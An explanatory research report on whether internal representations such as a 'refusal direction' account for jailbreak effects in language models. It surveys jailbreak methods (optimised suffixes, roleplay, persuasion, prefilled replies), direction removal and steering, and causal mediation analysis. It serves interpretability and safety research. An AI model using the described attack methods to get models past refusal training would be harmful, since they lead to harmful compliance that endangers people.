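# Whether a single internal representation can account for a jailbreak's full effect

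## What does it mean for a jailbreak to work through a representation?

A jailbreak is a prompt or context that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on conversations to follow instructions but refuse requests for help with serious harm. This training makes refusal likely but not certain. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests a hundred times each, without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a judge model counted at least one of the hundred replies as a success for the attacker.

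Interpretability researchers often explain a jailbreak by a single internal representation. On this account, some quantity inside the model represents "refuse this", and the attack prevents the refusal by lowering that quantity. This can mean that the representation accounts for some of the jailbreak's effect or for all of it. The two claims are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires some technical tools.

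### The main kinds of jailbreak

Call the harmful request on its own, which the model normally refuses, the plain request. Jailbreaks differ in what they do to it.

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) added to the end of a request. A computer search changes the string step by step until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 jailbreaks in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They found that these suffixes worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, and suspected that developers had trained the newer models to resist them.

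Roleplay attacks use ordinary language. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divide them into a persona, a fictional scenario, and closing task and output instructions, which surround an openly stated request. In persuasion attacks, a second language model reframes the request by rewriting it with logical appeals or a false account of its purpose. Souly and colleagues found this to be among the most effective methods they tried.

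In a forced opening, or "prefill", the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. The prompt stays the same. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) used this method to cut refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, from 100% to 3%.

### Where a representation sits

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, the token's state, and each layer adds something to that list:

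state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The same list of numbers represents topic, grammar, language, harmfulness and the beginnings of a decision to refuse, and a concept seldom has its own number.

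Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space of possible states. A state's position along a direction is a single number. Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran each of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the states at the tokens that the chat format places between the instruction and the reply. They then took the difference between the average state for harmful instructions and the average state for harmless ones.

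In a simplified example, each state has only two numbers. If the states for harmful requests average (4, 5) and those for harmless requests average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction, scaled to length one, is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the harmful average has position 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless average has position 1.4.

This gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on with little other disturbance to the model. So a model's "refusal direction" is selected for what it does when an experimenter intervenes on it.

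### Removing, adding and copying

Nearly all the evidence on representations and jailbreaks comes from three ways of tampering.

Removing a direction sets a state's component along it to zero and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If x is the state and r̂ is the direction scaled to length one, the new state is x − (x · r̂) r̂. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token so that later layers could not restore the direction.

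In the small example, removal takes the harmful average from 6.4 to 0, whereas harmless requests are around 1.4. The model's states may never naturally reach 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point about the method in general, and reports that removal made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. A model that produces nonsense has stopped refusing without complying.

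Steering means adding a direction to the model's internal state. The new state is x + αr, where r is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean and the experimenter chooses the strength α. At α = 1, the harmless mean (1, 1) moves exactly onto the harmful mean (4, 5). If the model uses this direction to decide whether to refuse, it should start refusing harmless requests. The experimenter can also choose a strength far outside the range that any prompt would produce.

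Activation patching copies a state from another run, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a strength for the intervention. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the state at some layer and token, then runs the model on a second prompt and replaces the state there with the saved one. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for the same request with and without a given part of the roleplay, copying from each run into the other at the tokens that introduce the reply. This method copies everything in the saved state, not only the concept of interest. A narrower version copies only the saved state's position along one direction and leaves the rest of the receiving state unchanged.

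Success with the first two operations is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it looks. They show how the model behaves when someone changes its activations directly, and a jailbreak may change them by less or in different places. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) explicitly acknowledges this limit, stating that its experiments add and remove refusal directions to test their relevance as representations, "rather than to establish causal mediation".

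### Reading a concept is not using it

Evidence from probes, small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's internal states (such as whether a request is harmful), is easier to get. But a probe can be perfectly accurate about something that plays no part in the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a toy network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two inputs, another holds the sum of all three, and a last one holds the third input. The output depends only on the unit with the full sum. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit can give the sum of the first two inputs correctly every time, yet the network would still answer 9 if that 5 were replaced with any other number.

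*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should only suggest hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. Probes can pick up accidental correlations, which are especially numerous in high-dimensional states.

Kwon's study of the forced opening shows the gap in a real model. Under the attack, the model complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests. A probe at the last token of the prompt gave the requests it answered an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without the attack and 0.055 for benign requests. The model's states therefore marked the requests as harmful as clearly as they did without the attack.

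As Kwon points out, part of that result was guaranteed. The model computes its states over the prompt before it gets to the reply, so words forced into the reply cannot change them. But unlike the toy network's first unit, the harm reading is connected to refusal. When Kwon weakened the forced opening so that the model refused 41 requests and let 29 through, the harm score predicted moderately well which requests were refused (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). Adding the harm direction to the states of the reply also brought back part of the refusal.

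### The diagram

A jailbreak works through a representation if the prompt changes some internal quantity, called the mediator, which in turn changes the response. The prompt can also affect the response by routes that bypass the mediator. The total effect is the change in an outcome, such as the refusal rate, between the plain request and the jailbroken one, and it is the sum of the effects along all these routes.

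A representation mediates a jailbreak's effect only if the jailbreak changes the representation and that change affects the model's output. Kwon's harm reading fails the first condition. The forced opening does not alter the state at the end of the prompt, so that state cannot carry any of the attack's effect, however much it matters to whether the model refuses in general. The toy network's first unit fails the second condition, because the attack changes it but that change does not affect the output.

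Even if a prompt changes the mediator and the mediator affects the response, very little of the jailbreak's effect may pass through the mediator. Suppose a roleplay prompt lowers a state's position on the refusal direction from 6.4 to 6.0, and removing the direction entirely abolishes refusal. The shift of 0.4 could well do nothing, and the roleplay could work through something else. Measuring how much of the effect passes through the mediator requires runs in which the mediator takes its value from one version of the prompt, with or without the roleplay, while the rest of the model processes the other.

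A prompt can also work in many other ways, such as by altering other directions in the same state or the states of earlier tokens that later layers use. Barez and colleagues warn, using refusal as their example, that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Other causally important structures may remain undiscovered in other layers and components.

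### What counts as the effect

We need to define the response as carefully as the representation in the middle of the diagram. A jailbreak can remove the refusal, and it can produce harmful compliance, meaning a response that actually gives the harmful content requested. It can also make any answer better or worse than the model could otherwise have given.

The traditional measure of refusal is a string match: a script looks for stock phrases of apology or inability and counts a reply without any of them as a non-refusal. This is cheap and anyone can reproduce it. Harmful compliance needs a judge that reads for content, either a person or another model. How far the two measures can part is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say a model refuses 100 harmful requests when they come plain, and that under some jailbreak it gives these 100 responses:

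| Response | Number | String match | Content judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in stock phrases | 6 | refusal | no harmful content |
| Apologises, then gives the content | 4 | refusal | harmful compliance |
| Gives the content | 35 | non-refusal | harmful compliance |
| Repeats or translates the request | 30 | non-refusal | no harmful content |
| Rambles or changes the subject | 25 | non-refusal | no harmful content |

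The jailbreak has an effect of 90 percentage points when measured by string match and 39 when measured by content. Suppose an experimenter restores some internal direction to its plain-request value, and this turns the 55 empty replies into refusals but leaves the other 45 unchanged. Most of the effect measured by string match disappears, while the effect measured by content stays at 39 points because the same 39 harmful answers remain.

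Real attacks produce gaps of this size and larger. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into languages with little training data on three open models. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to string matching, but in 4 according to a judge model that scored content. They read the 50 final responses selected from one of the models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that string matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

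The gap between not refusing and giving a harmful answer depends on the attack. Kwon also scored refusal by string match, then checked the content of the replies not counted as refusals, and 94% of them were coherent and harmful. String matching was therefore nearly good enough for that attack, which forces the opening of the reply.

Content judges also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. The best matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set of 400 responses. On a harder set, which left out explicit refusals, about a third of the responses that one widely used judge classed as successes were failures according to the human labels. Which judge is stricter can also depend on the attack. An attack built on nested fiction scored 0 of 150 with one of the evaluators that Nguyen and colleagues used and 56 of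 150 with another, but the first evaluator gave the translation attack the higher score. Chowdhury and colleagues add a third category, "other", to refusal and harmful compliance, which at least keeps the rambling replies from being counted as either.

Quality is the hardest of the three to score, because few people can tell a good answer to a dangerous question from a bad one, and when a model refuses the plain request, there is no answer to compare the jailbroken one with. Souly and colleagues include quality in a single score, which is zero for a refusal and otherwise the average of how specific and how convincing the reply is. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the same models before they had learned to refuse. Some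 jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and others by up to 92% of its original value. The loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

When a jailbreak makes a model's answers worse, the decline is hard to explain by changes in refusal alone. Souly and colleagues also tried their jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained out its safety behaviour. The jailbreaks that most increased compliance in safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Dolphin has almost no refusal left to suppress, so something else must have made its answers worse.

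## How is the mediated share of a jailbreak's effect calculated?

The calculation takes four runs of the model on the same harmful request. The first two are ordinary runs, one on the plain request and one on the jailbroken prompt. The third, the restoration test, uses the jailbroken prompt but sets the mediator to its value from the plain request, to measure how much refusal returns. The fourth, the transfer test, uses the plain request but sets the mediator to its value from the jailbroken prompt, to measure how much compliance appears.

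Suppose an experimenter does this for a set of harmful requests and records how often the model does not refuse. The rates here are invented:

| | Mediator at its plain value | Mediator at its jailbroken value |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model processes the plain request | 0.05 (plain run) | 0.35 (transfer test) |
| Rest of the model processes the jailbroken prompt | 0.40 (restoration test) | 0.90 (jailbroken run) |

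Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out which effects such runs measure. They start from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause reaches its outcome, and apply its definitions to activation patching:

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | jailbroken − plain | 0.85 |
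| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | jailbroken − restoration | 0.50 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | transfer − plain | 0.30 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | restoration − plain | 0.35 |
| Interaction (INT) | jailbroken − transfer − restoration + plain | 0.20 |

Changing the mediator alone raises non-refusal by 30 percentage points (the pure indirect effect, PIE), and changing everything else alone raises it by 35 (the pure direct effect, PDE). The other 20 points of the 85-point total effect (TE) appear only when both change together (the interaction, INT). So TE = PIE + PDE + INT. The natural indirect effect (NIE) includes the interaction as well as the PIE, so NIE = PIE + INT.

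The experimenter calculates the mediator's share by dividing the effect measured in each test by the total effect. The restoration test gives 0.50 / 0.85, or 59%, and the transfer test gives 0.30 / 0.85, or 35%. Both figures are correct, even though they describe the same mediator in the same model under the same attack.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The restoration test measures how much of the jailbreak's effect disappears when the mediator is kept from changing, so the change in the mediator is necessary for 59% of the effect. The transfer test measures how much of the effect that change produces by itself, so the change is sufficient for 35%.

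Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, illustrates this distinction with an invented training programme that raises students' exam pass rate from 24% to 70% and also leads them to do more homework. If students on the programme did only as much homework as they would have done without it, 14 of the 46 points would disappear, or 30.4% of the effect. If students outside the programme did as much homework as those on it, their pass rate would rise by only 3.5 points, less than 8% of the effect. The two percentages differ because homework raises the pass rate from 40% to 80% for students on the programme, but only from 20% to 30% for the others.

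In extreme cases, one test gives 100% and the other gives zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then works with them to fight the disease. Neither the drug nor the active proteins have any effect on the disease alone, so a restoration test on the proteins would attribute the whole cure to them, and a transfer test would attribute none of it. The results reverse if a jailbreak changes two things and either is enough to stop the model refusing. The transfer test then gives each change 100%, and the restoration test gives each zero because the other change still prevents refusal.

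The relevant figure depends on the claim. A developer who hopes to block an attack by holding a representation at its plain-request value needs to know the restoration figure. A researcher who claims that a jailbreak works by lowering a refusal direction, and that the rest of the prompt doesn't otherwise matter, also needs a high transfer figure.

The literature uses "natural indirect effect" for both. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, introduced the term for the transfer run, which leaves the patient untreated but gives the mediator the value it would have had under treatment. Others, including the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, define it as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is the restoration run. Pearl objects that this measures the mediator's change from treated back to untreated, the opposite direction from the total effect. Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues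 (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, call the restoration version the "total" indirect effect and the transfer version the "pure" one. The two are equal when there is no interaction. In this report, NIE means the restoration version, as it does for Vaidyanathan and colleagues, and PIE means the transfer version.

### Why interaction is hard to avoid

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the state at the point where a component writes to the stream is a sum:

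state = r + h

Here h is the output of the component under study, such as an attention head (one of the units in a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens). The term r is everything that reaches this point without passing through the component, including the state before the layer and the output of the layer's other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass. Replacing h doesn't change r, which still carries information about which prompt the model is processing. Similarly, after a change along a direction, later layers can still use the rest of the state and the states of earlier tokens.

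If later layers only weighted and added the numbers they received, a given change in h would have the same effect whatever r was. INT would be zero and the two tests would agree. But later layers also multiply, rescale and apply thresholds, so the effect of h depends on r. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction when the outcome varies smoothly with the state:

|INT| ≤ (change in the mediator) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature)

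The change in the mediator or the bypass is the distance between its values under the two prompts. The curvature measures how far the model's response departs from a straight line in the region between those values. INT is zero if either the mediator or the bypass does not change.

In a small example, let m be the mediator and b the bypass, both zero for the plain request, and let the outcome be a score equal to m + b + m × b. The two tests come apart as the prompts do:

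| Change in m and in b | TE | NIE | PIE | Share by restoration | Share by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 33% |

The choice of test hardly matters when two prompts are nearly identical, but a jailbreak prompt differs greatly from the plain request. Everything that a roleplay attack adds to a one-sentence request can change the bypass. The prompts also differ in length, so many tokens in one have no counterpart in the other. An experimenter can place the mediator at tokens that both prompts share, such as those that introduce the reply, but then whatever later layers take from earlier tokens counts as part of the bypass. The formula gives only an upper limit on the interaction, so a large distance allows a large interaction but doesn't guarantee one, and the experimenter needs the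 four runs to find out whether there is one.

The choice of scale can also create interaction. Suppose the log-odds of a non-refusal (the logarithm of the ratio of non-refusals to refusals) are −6 for the plain request. Changing the mediator adds 4, and changing everything else adds another 4, so the jailbroken prompt has log-odds of +2. On this scale INT is zero and the mediator's share is 50% by both tests. The corresponding non-refusal rates are 0.002 for the plain run, 0.12 for each crossed run, and 0.88 for the jailbroken run. On the rate scale, the mediator's share is 87% by the restoration test and 13% by the transfer test. The shares differ because adding 4 to the log-odds barely changes the rate when the model is almost certain to refuse, but changes it a lot when refusal is less certain. Shares reported on different scales are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same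 attack.

To check how often the choice of test changes the result in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked model components by NIE and again by PIE, then compared the rankings. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.10 to 0.996, with values of 0.509, 0.513 and 0.603 in between. The rankings nearly matched on one task when the second prompt differed from the first only by a like-for-like replacement of tokens, which also made the interaction almost disappear.

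### Components with backups

That task, indirect object identification, also provides the clearest example of a component that a single patch misses. The model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The comparison prompt uses the same template with different names, none of them repeated. The outcome is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Researchers understand unusually well how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, does this task, because an earlier team switched off whole groups of heads as well as single ones.

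The intact sentence here corresponds to the jailbroken prompt. Head 9 in layer 9 is one of the "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. In the transfer test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the head's value from the intact sentence into the comparison prompt, and the score difference rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. In the restoration test, they ran the intact sentence with the head's value from the comparison prompt, and the difference fell by only 0.294, ranking the head 12th. The interaction was −2.281. Another name mover ranked second in the transfer test but 142nd in the restoration test, where replacing its value slightly improved the model's performance.

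Backup heads account for part of this pattern. One of them contributed 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the name movers were turned off. Another went from lowering performance by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the name movers had about the same effect with the name movers on or off, even though their interactions were also negative. So a negative INT is a reason to look for a backup, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

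A transfer test can also miss important components. One of the heads that help detect the repeated name ranked second of the 144 in the restoration test, with an effect of 1.082, but 19th in the transfer test, with an effect of 0.020. Its output is useful only when other parts of the model are also processing the repeated name.

The same could happen with a jailbreak. Suppose a roleplay prompt lowers the refusal direction and also changes a second representation that produces compliance on its own. Restoring the direction would bring back little refusal, so an experimenter who ran only that test might conclude that the direction was irrelevant. The transfer test would show that lowering the direction was enough to stop the model refusing. If the direction instead worked only in combination with the second representation, the transfer test would produce little compliance, and an experimenter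 who ran only that test could wrongly dismiss the direction.

This also means that the shares of separate mediators may not sum to their combined share. In another GPT-2 task, completing a date with a later year, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that switching off one early feed-forward layer reduced performance by 0.374 and switching off another reduced it by 0.517. Switching off both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. If one study found that a refusal direction carried 50% of an attack's effect by the restoration test, and another found that a persona direction carried 30%, restoring both might undo either more or less than 80% of the effect.

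The direct way to find out is to test mediators in groups, but 20 candidates form more than a million possible groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider an exact search impossible for current models of interest. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues present a method that intervenes on several components at once and searches for the subsets that most affect a chosen outcome.

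Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that interaction can provide important information in medicine, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of language models. Other researchers treat interaction as a nuisance to eliminate. For a jailbreak, a large positive INT means that the attack depends on the mediator and something else changing together. It is better to report INT separately, because the NIE hides this dependence by assigning those points to the mediator, and the PIE hides it by leaving them out.

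### Why steering does not give a share

Many jailbreak experiments use neither crossed run, and only steer with a direction or remove it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that setting a component by hand to a value that alters its contribution will affect the behaviour, so such experiments can identify a cause. But calculating a mediated share requires the value that the mediator would naturally take under the other prompt.

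The earlier example of a roleplay prompt that lowers a state's position on the refusal direction from 6.4 to 6.0 shows the difference. Let the total effect again be 0.85, and suppose an experimenter intervenes on the plain request in three ways:

| Intervention on the plain request | Position on the direction | Non-refusal rate | Rise as a share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 0.05 | 0% |
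| Transfer test: set to the jailbroken value | 6.0 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Steering to the average for harmless requests | 1.4 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Removing the direction | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |

Only the 4% figure is evidence about how the roleplay works. The larger figures show that steering along the direction strongly affects refusal, but the roleplay barely moves the model along it. An experimenter could get almost any percentage in between by choosing the steering strength. Increasing the strength until the steered model complied as often as the jailbroken one would always give 100%, whatever the attack did.

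Statisticians make the same distinction between natural and controlled effects. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect, because a patient who takes as much aspirin as they would without treatment takes none. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the treatment. Both results are true, but only the natural one separates what the treatment does by itself from what it does through the patient's own use of aspirin. Pearl notes that indirect effects have only a natural version, because holding the mediator at a constant value cannot block the direct path.

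The natural value also differs from case to case. In *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour*, Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026) consider people who take more risks after a vaccination. To exclude this change, they would let each person behave as they would have without the vaccine, rather than assigning everyone the same number of social contacts. In a hypothetical case, the vaccine's effectiveness is 32.5% with the change in behaviour and 42.5% without it. A restoration test should likewise set the mediator for each jailbroken request to its value from the plain version of the same request. A common shortcut is to use an average over many requests, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces this average, so it defines neither a PIE nor an INT.

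Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment at the same time. Interpretability researchers, however, can run the same request with and without the jailbreak, save the mediator's value from each run and copy it into the other, so they have little reason to use an invented value when measuring the mediated share.

Even with a natural value, the direction may not represent what its name suggests. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes a direction in the name-completion task that looked correct when patched, although it belonged to a component outside the set of heads known to perform the task. A high share shows that patching the direction changes the outcome, but other evidence is needed to show that the direction represents refusal.

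### Small total effects

The mediated share is the NIE divided by the total effect, so when the total effect is small, a few changed judgments can shift the share a lot. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 requests with a weak attack, and the model fails to refuse 5 plain requests, 10 jailbroken ones and 7 in the restoration test. The total effect is 10 − 5 = 5 replies and the NIE is 10 − 7 = 3, so the share is 60%. If the judge had classed two more of the jailbroken replies as refusals, the total effect would be 3 and the NIE 1, for a share of 33%. If it had classed two fewer as refusals, the total effect would be 7 and the NIE 5, for a share of 71%.

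The same two-reply difference changes the share very little when the attack is strong. With 5 non-refusals on the plain requests, 90 on the jailbroken prompts and 40 in the restoration test, the share is 59%. Two more non-refusals on the jailbroken prompts would make it 60%, and two fewer would make it 58%.

With 100 requests, a rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a total effect of 5 points may be hard to distinguish from zero. If the total effect could plausibly be zero, the data don't put an upper limit on the mediated share. The share can also go above 100% or below zero when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In lecture slides on mediation, Shellenberger (2024) warns against using it alone as evidence for or against mediation.

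The total effect is small when an attack fails or when the model already answers many of the plain requests. A stricter measure of success can also shrink it. For the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the mediated share of the effect on refusal would be based on well over a hundred replies, but the share of the effect on harmful compliance would be based on four at most. Reporting the four rates with their margins of error lets readers see which of these situations applies.

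Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads that perform the name-completion task, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs exceeded the size of its mean. With a thousand pairs, they could still estimate the mean precisely. But a precise average of 50% could come from a mediator that carries half of the effect on every request, or from one that carries all of it on half the requests and none on the rest.

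## When is complete mediation true by construction?

At some places in a model, the mediated share is 100% for every request and every attack. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a place a complete cut. One example is the states of all tokens at a single layer. Another is the readout, the last token's state after the last layer, which the model uses to calculate its scores for the next token.

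Complete mediation is true by construction when an experimenter replaces every token's state at a layer, because each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. Suppose an experimenter runs one prompt and, at layer 10, replaces every token's state with the corresponding state from another prompt. Layer 11 and every later layer then receive exactly what they would have received from that other prompt, so the original prompt can no longer influence the next token. At the readout, the model rescales a single state and converts it into scores for the next token, so copying that one state has the same result.

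Suppose the probability that a reply opens with a refusal word is 0.95 on the plain request and 0.10 on the jailbroken prompt. At a complete cut, the restoration test gives 0.95 and the transfer test gives 0.10. The mediator's share of the effect is 100% in both tests, with no interaction, because no route bypasses it. The same would hold for two prompts about the weather, or for a model with random weights. Complete mediation by a whole layer is therefore true by construction and provides no information about jailbreaks. Whether mediation is complete becomes an empirical question for smaller parts, such as one token's state or its position along one direction.

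Tanyel and Ayvaz call a part of a layer a partial cut if the output also depends on the tokens left out. Their example is a film review in which two words, an adjective and a verb, are either favourable or hostile. The outcome is the log-odds that the model's next word is "terrible" rather than "great". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, copying all of layer 2 from the hostile review moved the outcome by exactly the total effect. Copying either word's state alone moved it about half as far. At layer 10, the verb's state carried only 9% of the total effect because most of the information had moved to later tokens.

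A partial cut can also produce more than 100% of the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the whole states at the adjective and verb positions produced 120.3% of the total effect at one layer and 121.7% at another. The mixture of states from two reviews moved the answer further than the second review did by itself.

### How far the identity reaches for a jailbreak

Copying a whole layer requires two prompts whose tokens correspond one to one, but a jailbroken prompt is usually longer than the plain request. An experimenter could replace the roleplay with neutral text of the same length, but the total effect would then be measured against that text instead of the plain request.

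The readout avoids this problem because it is a single state and nothing after it depends on the length of the prompt. But it determines only one token. Suppose an experimenter copies the readout from the plain request into the jailbroken run for the first token of the response. The model selects that token as it would have on the plain request, and perhaps begins an apology. To select the next token, it passes the first one through all its layers, and at each layer attention brings in information from the roleplay tokens, whose states the experimenter left unchanged. The model may then finish the apology or go on to comply.

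A whole-layer copy has the same limit even when the prompts match in length. After a copy at layer 10, the prompt's tokens still have their jailbroken states at layers 1 to 9, and every new token of the reply attends to those states at those layers, so the identity covers only the first token of the reply. Copying the readout again at every token would extend the identity to the whole reply, but the experimenter would then just be generating the plain request's reply indirectly.

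Refusal and harmful compliance are properties of whole replies, so the share of the effect that any one copied state carries has to be measured. The first few words can matter a great deal, as the forced opening did in Kwon's study. Restoring the first word of a refusal might well restore the rest, but this would be weak evidence about how the attack works, because every influence on that word passes through the readout.

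Chowdhury and colleagues copied states at the tokens that introduce the reply. Those tokens are a partial cut, so the results could have shown either complete or incomplete mediation.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Once an experimenter copies only part of a state, the result depends on how the parts combine. Let Δ be the difference between a token's states in the two runs, and let w be the sensitivity of the outcome to each number in the state. If d is a direction of length one, copying the state's position along d has approximately this effect:

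effect of d ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for any full set of mutually perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. This is a first-order result, so it treats the model's response as linear between the two states. It applies to smooth outcomes such as log-odds, but may not hold for a refusal rate over whole replies.

In a simplified example, a state has two numbers. The jailbreak raises the first by 13 and the second by 3. Each unit of the first adds 0.1 to a compliance score, and each unit of the second subtracts 0.1.

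| Part copied | Change in the state | Effect per unit | Effect on the score | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 13 | +0.1 | +1.3 | 130% |
| Second number | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −30% |
| Whole state | both | | +1.0 | 100% |

The first number exceeds the total because the second offsets part of it. A roleplay could actually have this effect, for instance if it weakened refusal along one axis but strengthened it along the other by describing a crime.

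The choice of axes alone can also produce this pattern. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the input changes only the first of two numbers, by 1, and the outcome is equally sensitive to both. Copying the first number gives an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole state. Copying along a direction tilted 22.5 degrees towards the second number changes the first number by 0.854 and the second by 0.354, for an effect of 1.207. Copying along the perpendicular direction gives an effect of −0.207, even though nothing in the input opposes the main effect. The tilted direction has a larger effect only because copying along it changes the second number, which the input did not change.

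A direction with a 120% share has therefore not captured a concept better than one with 100%.

### Training a direction for a larger effect

Tilted directions are a practical concern because a common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), selects them. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a direction so that copying a state's position along it from one input into another makes the model give the first input's answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines this kind of copying for variables that the network spreads over many numbers.

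The usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding the direction for making that answer more probable until the answer is nearly certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS this way at the readout of fourteen models, where copying the whole state gives exactly the total effect. The trained directions had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, penalising effects either larger or smaller than the total effect. Directions trained from the same starting points then had effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%.

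Their theory also predicts how large the excess can be. When the outcome is always a choice between the same two answers, the limit depends on a single angle θ, between the average change in the state and the direction to which the output is sensitive:

largest effect of one direction ÷ effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

The median angle they measured was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

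In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at the same layer and region of the sentence at 16,489 of 18,221 sites inside the network. At the verb in the film review, at layer 10, DAS moved the answer by 86% of the total effect and the whole state moved it by 9%. Most of the difference came from attention. Holding the attention weights at their values from the unpatched run reduced the effect of DAS to 9% as well. When the direction was instead trained to match the whole state's effect at each site, its effect was close to that of the whole state.

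Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reliably remove the excess. DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases on new sentence templates for the name-completion task with two names, although changing the template or construction often eliminated the excess on other tasks. The excess can also occur without training. Across the sites inside the network, excluding the name-completion task, the difference of means produced 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole states. An untrained direction halfway between the difference of means and the direction of greatest sensitivity produced 2.11 times as much.

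This is fairly reassuring about refusal directions, which researchers usually find by a difference of means, but the theoretical guarantee applies only when those means come from the two kinds of input that the experimenter is comparing. A refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless requests, whereas a jailbreak experiment compares plain and jailbroken ones. The share along a refusal direction could therefore be higher or lower than the share for the whole state. All fourteen models were also base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so none of these figures comes from a jailbreak experiment.

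### The dispute over dormant pathways

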